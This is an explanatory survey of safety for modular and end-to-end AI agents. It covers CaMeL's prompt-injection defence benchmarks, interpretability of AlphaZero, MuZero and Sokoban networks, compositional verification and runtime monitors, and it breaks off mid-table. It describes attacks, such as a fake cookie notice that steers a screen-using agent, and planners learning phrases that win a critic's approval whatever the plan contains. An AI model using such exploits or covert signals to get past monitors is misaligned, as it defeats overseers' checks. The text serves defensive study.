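Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. They ran five language models on 112 tasks, with and without CaMeL protecting each agent. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had not turned on any security policies, so the drop came from fixing the plan in advance.

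Policy checks can reduce task completion much further. On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of resistance to prompt injection, Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. With its checks on, their own system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. This suggests that a better implementation could avoid much of the loss, although they tested only one kind of task.

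Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it. All the attacks that still succeeded had passed from one agent to another. A modified version of CaMeL that keeps instructions and data apart between agents also stopped these attacks, but it lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points.

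Most of that improvement came from two older models. The attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% on GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%, so CaMeL may not be worth the lost tasks for developers using these newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on GPT-5.5's result, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. In a large separate exercise where people adapted their attacks to the target, every leading model tested failed to resist some of them. CaMeL is therefore most useful where an attacker has a strong reason to keep trying and a single success would do serious harm.

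Separating the planner reduces performance more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because the method forced them to check the screen before acting.

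Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit the plan's branches. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click on it and open a malicious site. The agent is still following its plan, so the attack doesn't violate the guarantee. Policies for clicks are hard to write, because a click at a given point might close a window or delete a file. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, or asking a second model, can catch some of these tricks, but neither check comes with a guarantee.

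## How much of a modular agent remains unreadable?

CaMeL's privileged model writes a program that anyone can read, but its reasons for choosing those steps remain unreadable. Most modular agents have at least one unreadable part. How much this matters depends on which part it is and how many of the agent's decisions rely on it.

### What AlphaZero's search tree shows

After each of AlphaZero's searches, an operator can list the moves the program tried, how often it tried each one and how well each did. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the rule for choosing which move to try next in MuZero, which inherited much of its search from AlphaZero. The program picks the move with the highest

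Q + c × P × √M / (1 + N)

Q is the average value the search has found so far after the move, P is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, M is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is about 1.25.

Suppose M is 100. Move A has Q = 0.10, P = 0.60 and N = 50, so it scores 0.247. Move B has Q = 0.15, P = 0.05 and N = 5, so it scores 0.254 and the search tries it next. If the network had given B a probability P of 0.01, B would have scored 0.171 and the search would have tried A instead.

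An operator can check all of this arithmetic. But P comes from the network, and so does Q, except where a simulated line reaches the end of the game. In the middle of a chess game few lines do, so the tree mostly shows how the program combined numbers that nobody can explain.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tried to explain those numbers using probes, which are simple models trained to read specific information out of a network's activations. They took scores for ideas such as king safety and mobility from the chess engine Stockfish 8 and added 116 concepts of their own. For each concept, they trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training. They measured accuracy on new positions with r², which is 1 for perfect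 predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 by the tenth of the 20 main layers in AlphaZero's network. They could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Other concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to find or seemed to be absent. The most extreme errors included 12 positions that a probe rated better for White than Stockfish did, and White could take Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish searches further in the middle of an exchange, so its scoring function doesn't need to account for the capture, but AlphaZero's network does.

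McGrath and colleagues also approximated the network's value output with a weighted sum of familiar concepts. When they used only piece counts, the weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. The weighted sum gives an operator a rough written version of the learned value function. But McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe shows only a correlation. The network may represent something that usually accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself, or it may represent the concept without using it.

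In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) pushed the activations of AlphaZero's network in the direction that represented a known strategic theme. The network then solved more puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that it uses such concepts. They also looked for concepts that people had not named, by comparing the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected and finding a direction in the activations that separated them. They discarded 97.6% of the candidates for failing a test of whether another network could learn them, and then 27.1% of the rest because they weren't new enough.

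Four grandmasters then tried puzzles built on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages work out at these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
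| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The numbers are small, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the gains are only suggestive. Still, the players called some moves "something new" and "not natural". If AlphaZero's value function depends partly on ideas that the world's best players have no words for, an operator who probes it for familiar concepts will miss some of what decides its moves. The grandmasters were also experts in a game with fixed rules and could check each idea by playing it out, advantages that few operators would have.

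### Value equivalence

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how MuZero's search moves between learned hidden states instead of real board positions. This makes MuZero harder to read, because each hidden state is a list of numbers produced by a network.

Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero's hidden states only to predict reward, value and policy, so the states don't have to contain enough to reconstruct what the agent saw. The aim is value equivalence: from the same real starting point, a sequence of actions should earn the same total reward in the model as in the world. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses MuZero's training in these terms.

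Two situations that earn the same reward can therefore share a hidden state, even if one of them is dangerous. Suppose the delivery robot can reach a door through two dry corridors, each four steps long. A child is playing on the floor of the right one, and the robot can squeeze past without slowing down. The reward is still −1 for each step and −5 for each wet cell.

| Corridor | What is there | True total reward | Hidden state | Predicted total reward |
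|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Nothing | −4 | z | −4 |
| Right | A child | −4 | z | −4 |

The model represents both corridors as the same state, z, and every prediction it was trained to make is correct. An operator then adds a penalty of 100 for passing close to a person. The true totals become −4 and −104, but a penalty term that takes z as its input has to give both corridors the same score. For the same reason, no decoder could tell from z which corridor has the child in it.

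If the child had reduced the robot's reward at all, for instance by making it stop, training would have made the model distinguish the two corridors. The model is therefore most likely to omit facts about harms that the reward leaves out, which are the harms an operator is most likely to want to add to the reward later. This also limits the advantage Oh sees in world models, that engineers can reuse them with a new goal, because a value-equivalent model is reliable only for the rewards it was trained on.

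Engineers can reduce the problem by making the model predict more. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), as the set of policies and value functions a model must get right grows, fewer models remain value-equivalent, until only the true model is left. In the example, training the model to predict whether a person is nearby would be enough. But somebody has to think of that in advance, just as with a written objective.

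### What MuZero's model contains

MuZero can merge such states but doesn't have to, so experiments are needed to find out what its states contain. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on Go, Gomoku and three Atari games together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen. Adding the decoder had little overall effect on how well the agents played, so some readability may be possible without much loss of performance.

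For familiar Go and Gomoku positions, the decoded stones were accurate. The stones blurred when the model predicted 20 moves ahead, but the course of the game was still recognisable. The Atari predictions were worse, especially beyond the five steps that MuZero predicts during training. Moving objects blurred, and in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the decoded picture left out the ball. In every game, decoding was also less accurate for unfamiliar positions.

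The agent probably had some information about where the ball was, even though the ball is missing from the decoded pictures, because it scored about 359 points a game, which would be hard otherwise. A ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little error for a decoder trained to match whole pictures. An operator checking decoded plans could therefore miss a small but important object that the model did represent. The training also rewarded MuZero for keeping its states decodable, so the states of an ordinary MuZero may be harder to read than these.

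He and colleagues tested the model's predictions rather than its pictures. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout, then compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the true rewards. The errors were close to zero for short sequences, and larger for longer sequences and for those the agent was unlikely to choose.

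The researchers then ran the same search with the learned model and with a perfect one. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the learned value function with random play inside the model. When they also removed the learned move probabilities, so that the search treated all actions alike, planning with MuZero's model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and did much worse than planning with the perfect model in Cart Pole. When they restored the learned probabilities, planning did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the move probabilities both save time and keep the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

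Correcting a MuZero-style agent by editing its objective is difficult because a new objective usually calls for actions that the agent seldom took in training, and the model predicts the results of those actions worst. The problem may be smaller in some domains. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero played as well as AlphaZero, which used the exact rules, even when MuZero searched for 10 seconds a move after training with searches of about a tenth of a second.

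LeCun's preferred kind of world model, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), avoids part of this. It learns to predict a representation of what the agent will observe, regardless of reward, so its training favors keeping some facts that don't affect the reward. But *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) explains that JEPA's main advantage is that it can discard surface details that are hard to predict. Training determines which details it discards, and these could include the movements of a child, which are hard to predict and may matter more than anything else in the scene.

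Some designs make predictions that people can see. In robotics, for example, a model may generate a video of what an action would lead to. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) notes that developers often use a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to rate these videos. A person can watch the video, but the score that determines whether the robot goes ahead comes from another opaque network.

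### When every module is a language model

Many agents now consist of several language models, in which one writes a plan, another criticises it and a third carries it out. An operator can read and store their plain-language messages and block a plan, but the messages may not show how each model reached its decision. Suppose a delivery company's planner writes "Take the parcels through the east entrance", and the critic replies "Approved. The route is safe." The critic could send that reply because it had checked the route or because it approves any confident-sounding plan. Asking the critic for its reasons produces more text, which may or may not reflect how it reached the decision.

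Separating the critic from the planner still helps, because operators can test the critic alone. They can give it 100 plans with known faults and count how many it approves. They can also replace it with ordinary code wherever the requirement is precise enough, as the LLM-Modulo design does with its hard critics. Neither is possible if one network plans and criticises in a single pass.

Imgrund and colleagues examined a critic of this kind. Before an agent runs a command on a computer, a language model trained as a world model predicts, in readable text, what the computer would display, and the agent uses the prediction to decide whether to go ahead. The researchers built test scripts designed to expose weaknesses, and for some categories the models predicted wrongly in up to 95% of cases. An attacker who can cause such an error could get a harmful action approved.

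They consider some of the causes fundamental. No general method can predict how long a program will run without running it, some programs depend on chance, and no model includes every detail of the machine it imitates. The 95% comes from scripts chosen to be difficult, so it isn't an error rate for everyday work, but a safety check has to work in difficult cases. Running the command in a virtual machine, an isolated software copy of a computer, is less flexible but gives more reliable predictions.

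### Messages that carry more than they show

Modules can pass activations directly to each other instead of communicating in words. This avoids the work of converting information into text and loses less of the information. MuZero's networks exchange hidden states in this way. The modules are still separate, but an operator who records their messages gets only lists of numbers.

Messages that look readable can also have a second meaning. If engineers train a planner and a critic together and reward both when the critic approves a plan, the planner may learn to use certain phrases that get approval whatever the plan contains. The phrases would look normal to a person reading the log.

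Researchers have studied a simple form of this in concept-bottleneck models. Such a model first scores a list of concepts that people have named, such as "wet" or "occupied", and then makes its decision from those scores alone. The aim is to let a person see and correct everything the decision is based on. Leakage occurs when the scores carry information about something other than their named concepts.

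Suppose the delivery robot's perception network scores each cell for wetness from 0 to 1, and engineers train it together with the planner. The network could learn to give 0.93 to an ordinary puddle and 0.97 to a puddle near a staircase. An operator would read both scores as "wet", but the planner could treat them differently. Yes-or-no answers for ten concepts can carry at most 10 bits of information. Scores with two decimal places have 101 possible values each, so ten of them can carry about 67 bits, and the concept names account for only a small part of that capacity.

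Rounding every score to yes or no blocks most of this leakage, but it makes decisions less accurate if the ten concepts leave out something important. Training the perception network separately removes the pressure to encode extra information in its scores. Some information can still leak, because an uncertain score varies with other features of the scene, and the planner can learn to use that variation. Yes-or-no labels can also be misused, as when training led the robot's map to mark doormats as wet.

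### World models written as code

A learned world model can be readable. WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024, has a language model write its world model as a Python program. The agent acts, records what happens and compares the results with the program's predictions. When they differ, the language model revises the program. The program must also imply that the agent can reach its goal, which leads the agent to try possibilities it hasn't yet seen. A planner then uses the program to search for a plan, as it would use hand-written rules.

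For the delivery robot, part of such a program might be:

```
def next_cell(cell, move, floor):
    target = neighbour(cell, move)
    if floor[target] == "wall":
        return cell
    return target
```

In these lines, a wall stops the robot but a closed door doesn't. If the robot had met no closed doors during practice, the program would fit all the robot's experience. An engineer who read the program could still notice the omission and fix it by changing one line. In a MuZero-style model, the same gap would be spread across the weights, and the engineer would probably discover it only when the robot hit a door.

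Later systems have extended the idea. PoE-World (2025) combines many small programs, each describing one regularity, and learns a weight for each. Each program is readable, but it is harder to see what hundreds of them predict together. Such models show that engineers can get a readable world model without writing it themselves, whether or not it improves an agent's scores.

The approach works best where the world consists of distinct objects that follow definite rules. A robot with a camera still needs a network to decide which cells are walls, and `next_cell` will be wrong if that network misclassifies them. A deep search may also need a learned value function. The program itself becomes harder to follow as a language model adds exceptions to fit new data.

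The name "code world model" can be confusing because some researchers also use it for neural networks trained to predict what a program will do without running it. CWM, one of the models that Imgrund and colleagues tested, is such a network, and its workings are as hard to read as those of any other language model.

### Swapping the opaque parts

Counting readable components is a poor way to judge a pipeline, because a single opaque one may decide everything. A better test is to keep the readable parts fixed, alter the opaque ones and see how many decisions change:

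share changed = (situations in which the agent acts differently) / (situations tested)

All of the planning is readable in the delivery robot that lists every route and scores each one with the written formula. In the version that searches only two steps ahead, retraining the value function with a different *w* can change the route even though the formula stays the same.

Existing experiments come close to this test. Jinke He and colleagues kept MuZero's search procedure fixed and swapped the world model and the move probabilities, but they measured scores rather than individual decisions. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with the same rules and code but different random starting weights. In a well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two networks gave one reply a probability of at least 85%, and the other two gave a different reply at least 88%. These were the networks'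 preferences before any search, and search might have brought them closer together.

Both replies are good chess moves, so it also matters which decisions change. To assess safety, an operator would count harmless differences in style separately from changes that cross a limit, such as entering a forbidden area or sending data to a stranger.

The result also depends on the replacement. Random weights would change almost every decision and reveal little. A second network trained in the same way shows how much depends on chance in training. The most useful replacement for safety is a network trained towards a different goal, which shows how far a hidden goal could steer the agent without any visible change to the readable parts.

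Operators can also alter one part at a time. In the CaMeL example where the client's address comes from the user's contacts, replacing the quarantined model can change the email's wording but not its recipient, while replacing the privileged model can change the whole plan. In a pipeline of language models, replacing the critic shows how many approvals depend on that network. Tests need to include rare situations where a mistake would do harm, because a robot that makes the same choice on a thousand ordinary floors may still choose differently with a child in the corridor.

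## If every component is assured, is the whole agent assured?

Swapping components shows how much each opaque one matters, but builders also have to show that the assembled agent is safe. They would naturally check each component alone and then combine the results, which nobody can do with an end-to-end agent. Engineers have a formal method for combining the results, but it fails for learned components. Accidents have also happened in systems whose components all worked.

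### A contract for each component

In an assume-guarantee contract, a component promises some property of its output, provided that its inputs and surroundings meet a stated condition. Two contracts link up when one component's promise supplies the condition that the next one needs. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, start from the simplest rule of this kind:

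if M₁ guarantees P whenever A holds, and M₂ guarantees A, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P

Engineers can then check M₁ and M₂ separately instead of exploring every state of the combined system, which usually has far too many.

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) has to stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. It brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres.

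| Component | Condition | Promise | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Clear daylight, and an obstacle 30 m ahead | Reports the obstacle within 0.2 seconds | 3 m |
| Planner | Perception has reported an obstacle | Orders full braking within 0.1 seconds | 1.5 m |
| Controller | The planner has ordered full braking, and the road is dry | Stops the car within 22.5 m | 22.5 m |

The distances add up to 27 metres, so the car stops 3 metres short of the obstacle. The proof doesn't cover a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s². There, the car needs 37.5 metres to stop and hits the obstacle, even though no component has violated its specification.

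Engineers can prove the planner's guarantee from its code and the controller's guarantee from a model of the car. This works well for conventional control systems. For instance, Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020) used contracts to prove that two simulated vehicles met a safety specification in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*.

Perception has no such proof if it relies on a neural network. Nobody has an exact definition of an obstacle in terms of pixels, so there is no exact statement to prove. Testing every input is also infeasible, because there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. A change too small for a person to notice can also alter the network's output. Without a proof for perception, the other two contracts prove only that the car stops if perception works.

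### Attempts to supply the missing link

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu propose guaranteeing a network's behavior for only some inputs. They group similar training examples that share a label, draw a region around each group, and use a solver to prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the region. On networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, they proved 177 regions safe. They ruled out every wrong answer in 125 of these regions, and only particular wrong answers in the other 52.

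These networks take five numbers as input, which makes them far easier to analyse than a network that processes camera images. The proof shows only that a network's answer is constant within a region. The claim that this answer is correct throughout the region is a hypothesis based on the training examples. The proof guarantees nothing outside these regions, so the system has to detect unfamiliar inputs and respond safely.

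*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests leaving the learned component unspecified and writing a specification for the whole system, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, applied this approach to emergency braking. They analysed the system once with a perfect image classifier and once with a classifier that was always wrong. Where the outcome was the same, perception made no difference, so they searched only the remaining situations for images that the real classifier gets wrong. They then checked whether each mistake would break the specification. This method finds dangerous errors efficiently, but they say it can't be expected to prove such systems correct.

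A later method derives what the rest of the system needs from perception. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examines an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction. The researchers analysed the controller and the aircraft's movement assuming the network could return any estimate, and calculated which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe.

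The resulting condition is less strict than requiring accurate estimates. In the coarsest version of the analysis, the network can return nine different estimates. When the aircraft is well off the line and heading further away, three of the nine are safe, and two of those three are wrong. The two wrong estimates are safe because they still make the controller turn the aircraft back.

The researchers could not feasibly prove that the network always returns safe estimates, so they turned the requirement into a monitor that checks the network's output. In their model, the aircraft with the monitor never broke either safety rule. But for both versions of the network they tested, the probability of at least one estimate violating the requirement approached 1 as the run got longer. The aircraft therefore also needs a safe fallback for when the monitor detects a violation.

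### What component figures leave out

When builders can't prove that a component works, they can measure how often it does. Suppose an agent has five components that are each 99% reliable, and every step needs all five. If their failures are independent, a step succeeds with probability 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. The chance of getting through 100 steps without a failure is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is under 1%. If the agent can't repair a failed step, this is also its chance of completing a 100-step task. The result would be very different if failures were correlated or the agent could repair failed steps.

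| Assumptions | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Independent failures, no repairs | 0.7% |
| All five components fail on the same steps, no repairs | 37% |
| Independent failures, nine in ten failed steps repaired | 61% |

An agent with these component figures could therefore finish almost none of its tasks or most of them. The figures are also weak evidence about safety, because many failed steps only waste time.

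Failures that coincide help in this calculation, but they are dangerous when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If a planner and its checker each overlook 1% of hazards, both will miss one hazard in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but one in 100 if they overlook the same hazards. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of learned agents for engineering work, notes that the nuclear industry worries most about software faults common to every identical copy. The industry's established defence is to use differently designed systems.

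Search causes another problem because it can favour the plans that a component has assessed wrongly. Suppose a safety model assesses 1,000 candidate plans and wrongly rates 10 of them as safe. A planner that chose at random would pick one of those 10 only 1% of the time. But if those 10 also score best on the planner's objective, a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose one of them every time. This can easily happen because precautions usually lower a plan's score. For example, a route across fresh paint may score best because it leaves out the detour.

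Errors unrelated to cost also build up if a planner keeps trying. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a checker that wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous actions. If a planner submits 10 dangerous actions in turn and carries out the first one accepted, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 50 actions it is 92%. These figures assume the checker's errors are independent. If it would make the same mistake on every action, trying again adds no risk. The LLM-Modulo design also sends rejected plans back for another attempt, so repeated attempts could get a bad plan past its critics if they are language models that sometimes err.

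A world model's accuracy is misleading for similar reasons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey drawing on 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. They call an error decision-critical if it changes a decision that matters for safety, such as whether a plan is allowed or which plan ranks as safest.

Suppose the delivery robot could use either of two maps of a floor with 1,000 cells. The first is 95% accurate and mislabels 50 cells, all in storerooms the robot never enters. The second is 99.9% accurate, but its one error labels a wet cell on the shortest route as dry, so a robot using it goes through the puddle.

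In their survey, Wang and colleagues separate evidence about a model's predictions from evidence about the planner's choices, the agent's behaviour and its long-term operation. Good results for one don't guarantee good results for the others, and few studies trace an error from a prediction to its consequences. Wang and colleagues still consider it useful to distinguish these functions, even in an end-to-end agent, because otherwise nobody can tell whether unsafe behaviour began with a bad prediction, a bad objective or a bad choice of plan.

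### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argues in a column in Communications of the ACM that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who use it and the environment it works in. In her view, engineers can trace a hazard from the system down to the components that contribute to it, but they can't conclude that the system is safe by showing that each component is safe alone.

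Her book *Engineering a Safer World* uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft extended its legs during the descent, they produced a false signal, which was normal for the legs. The software treated the signal as a sign of landing, as specified, and shut down the engines too early. The lander crashed even though both the legs and the software had met their requirements.

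The column's example of the Ariane rockets applies more directly to modular agents, whose parts are meant to be replaceable. The software that tracked the rocket's position and motion was safe in Ariane 4 but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. A module's good record in one agent is therefore limited evidence of how it will behave in another.

Contracts can answer part of this objection. The lander's software needed the legs to send a signal only on landing, but they could also send one at other times. Comparing the two contracts would have exposed the mismatch, if somebody had written both down. Leveson would probably reply that writing the contracts is the step that goes wrong. She reports that virtually all the software-related accidents she has studied came from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification only shows that two formal models agree.

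This is good evidence about how accidents happen but weaker evidence about the value of verification, because accident reports can't include the accidents that verification prevented. Still, her point seems to apply more strongly to learned components, which nobody builds from a complete set of requirements.

She also distrusts calculations like the one with five components. Most such assessments count only random hardware failures and treat them as independent. In almost every accident she examined, a risk assessment had concluded that the accident could not or would not happen.

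Leveson's method starts with the losses people want to avoid, then identifies control actions that could lead to them. For the delivery robot, analysts might ask what happens if the planner orders a movement based on an old map or orders a stop too late. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites a study that applied the method to an AI system and found possible causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss. The study did not compare the method with other structured ones. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats the method's usefulness for AI as an open question and warns that people may assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis.

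Researchers who work on compositional verification now accept much of Leveson's argument. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, agree that a model's strong benchmark results don't show that the system around it behaves correctly. They would still write contracts for learned components, but as statements of what each component is meant to do rather than guarantees. A perception component would have to report its uncertainty and return "unknown" when its conditions fail. Their paper is a research agenda. In 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* noted that no theory of compositional design existed for AI-based systems, and much of that theory still has to be developed.

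### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers who can't prove a learned component safe can still limit what it does when it fails. Runtime assurance checks a system while it runs and intervenes before the system breaks a safety rule. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which GURU credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers safely. A complex controller without guarantees normally runs the system, a monitor watches for danger, and a simple verified controller takes over when necessary.

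In the braking example, suppose the monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds. At its top speed of 15 m/s, the car travels 1.5 metres before the next check and then needs 22.5 metres to stop. The monitor can therefore leave the complex planner in control while the nearest obstacle is more than 24 metres away, and brake otherwise. The calculation is the same whether the planner is modular or end-to-end. Like the verifier in Guaranteed Safe AI, such a monitor provides readable safety rules without requiring a readable planner.

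Some aircraft use the same idea. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system whose backup controller rolls the aircraft and pulls up in a fixed manoeuvre.

The monitor still has to detect obstacles, so the perception problem remains. It may be easier to solve, because the monitor needs only the distance to the nearest object, which radar could provide. If obstacles move, the monitor also has to predict where they will go. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates everywhere its vehicle could soon be and switches controllers if that area overlaps with an obstacle or the predicted path of another vehicle. It assumes that the other vehicle will keep its speed and direction for a short time, which would be wrong if the driver braked.

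A safe backup can also be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proposes a version of Simplex that remains safe even if the backup controller is faulty, so nobody has to verify that controller in advance. Another difficulty is that the traditional backup never returns control. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) let the neural controller resume control and retrain it so that it needs fewer interventions.

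The protection covers only the rules the monitor checks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such systems for cars prevent collisions or keep the car on the road. They don't check whether an instruction will leave the car unable to complete its journey.

Wan and colleagues set out when a safety case can rest on the monitor alone. Instead of judging each proposal as it arrives, the monitor must work out a set of acceptable actions without relying on anything the planner tells it. The agent may carry out only actions in that set, and otherwise a verified fallback takes over. The probability of breaking the safety rule is then at most

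α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where α_t is the largest probability that the set at step *t* contains any dangerous action, and η is the probability that the safety case for the rest of the system is wrong. If each α is 1 in 10,000 over 100 steps and η is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is at most 1.1%. Engineers can replace the planner without changing this limit, and retries no longer matter, because every action in the set is safe unless the whole set has failed. The paper is still a draft, and its guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of the state of the world.

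The same paper proves a limit on what any monitor can do. Suppose two situations call for different decisions. If α is the risk of approving something dangerous, β is the chance of withholding something useful, and δ measures how well the monitor's observations separate the two situations (0 if they look identical), then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

The two corridors that a world model like MuZero's could represent as the same state are an extreme case. A monitor that received only that state would have a δ of 0. If it let the robot into the empty corridor 90% of the time, it would let the robot into the corridor with the child just as often. Separating the monitor from the planner helps little if both depend on the same incomplete world model.

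### Teams of language models

Runtime assurance is harder to apply to language-model agents because many of their tasks have no safe fallback like braking. An agent that stops halfway through reorganising a company's files may leave them in a worse state than before. GURU uses the Simplex pattern where a good fallback exists. Learned agents propose actions, a rules engine checks them, and a validated solver or similar program can take over. Other systems use a second language model to check the first. *Soteria* (2026) notes that such a checker has its own probabilistic failures, so its chance of failing at least once also grows with repeated attempts.

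In the survey *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) concludes that developers must enforce safety across everything an agent retrieves, receives from tools and does, not only in its final answer.

Interactions between agents create further failures. Mert Cemri and colleagues' 2025 paper *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types in three broad groups: flaws in how people specified or designed the system, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. An agent that fails to pass on something another agent needs might look faultless when tested alone, so testing each agent separately isn't enough. In the CaMeL experiments, for instance, the only attacks that still worked had passed between individually protected agents. The taxonomy doesn't show, however, that a team of agents is less safe than a single agent doing the same work.

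## What have researchers found inside networks that plan?

An end-to-end agent has no separate planner, so to read its plans, researchers have to find them in the network's activations. They have done this most thoroughly in a small network that plays Sokoban. In chess networks and language models they have found only parts of plans, and some of these networks hold information about what comes next without using it.

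### Reading a plan, then changing it

In the first of the usual method's two steps, researchers train a probe to predict the agent's future actions from its present activations. Most use linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, and are probably too simple to compute a plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues checked this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) by training similar probes on the Sokoban board instead of the network's activations. Those probes did far worse, so the network must have done most of the computation needed to predict the actions.

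An accurate probe still shows only a correlation, as with the chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. The second step is therefore to edit the activations until the probe detects a different plan, then check whether the agent follows it.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, make the smallest edit that raises the probe's score for a chosen action to a target α:

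h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here *h* is the list of activations and *p* is the list of the probe's weights. If the activations are 3 and 1 and both weights are 1, the score is 4. To reach a target of 10, the edit adds 3 to each activation, making them 6 and 4. The agent's behaviour may not change if the target is too low, and can become random if it is too high.

### The Sokoban network's plans

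Guez and colleagues judged, from the network's behaviour, that it was planning. Later researchers trained their own copies and looked inside. The network has three layers, which it runs through three times before each action. Each layer keeps 32 grids of numbers, called channels, laid out like the board. The activations for a square of the board sit at the matching place in each grid, which makes the network unusually easy to study.

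Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The arrows changed as the network ran. In one level, they first showed an obvious but blocked route, then a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows became more accurate predictions of its later actions.

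To test whether the arrows controlled the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent, or a box, towards the long one. On 200 levels of each kind, edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way 98.8% of the time and push the box the long way 80.6% of the time. Edits of the same size in random directions succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

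Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024 on standard levels that a greedy player can't solve. Their box probe predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The table compares its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, with those of three other probes.

| What the probe reads | F1 | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
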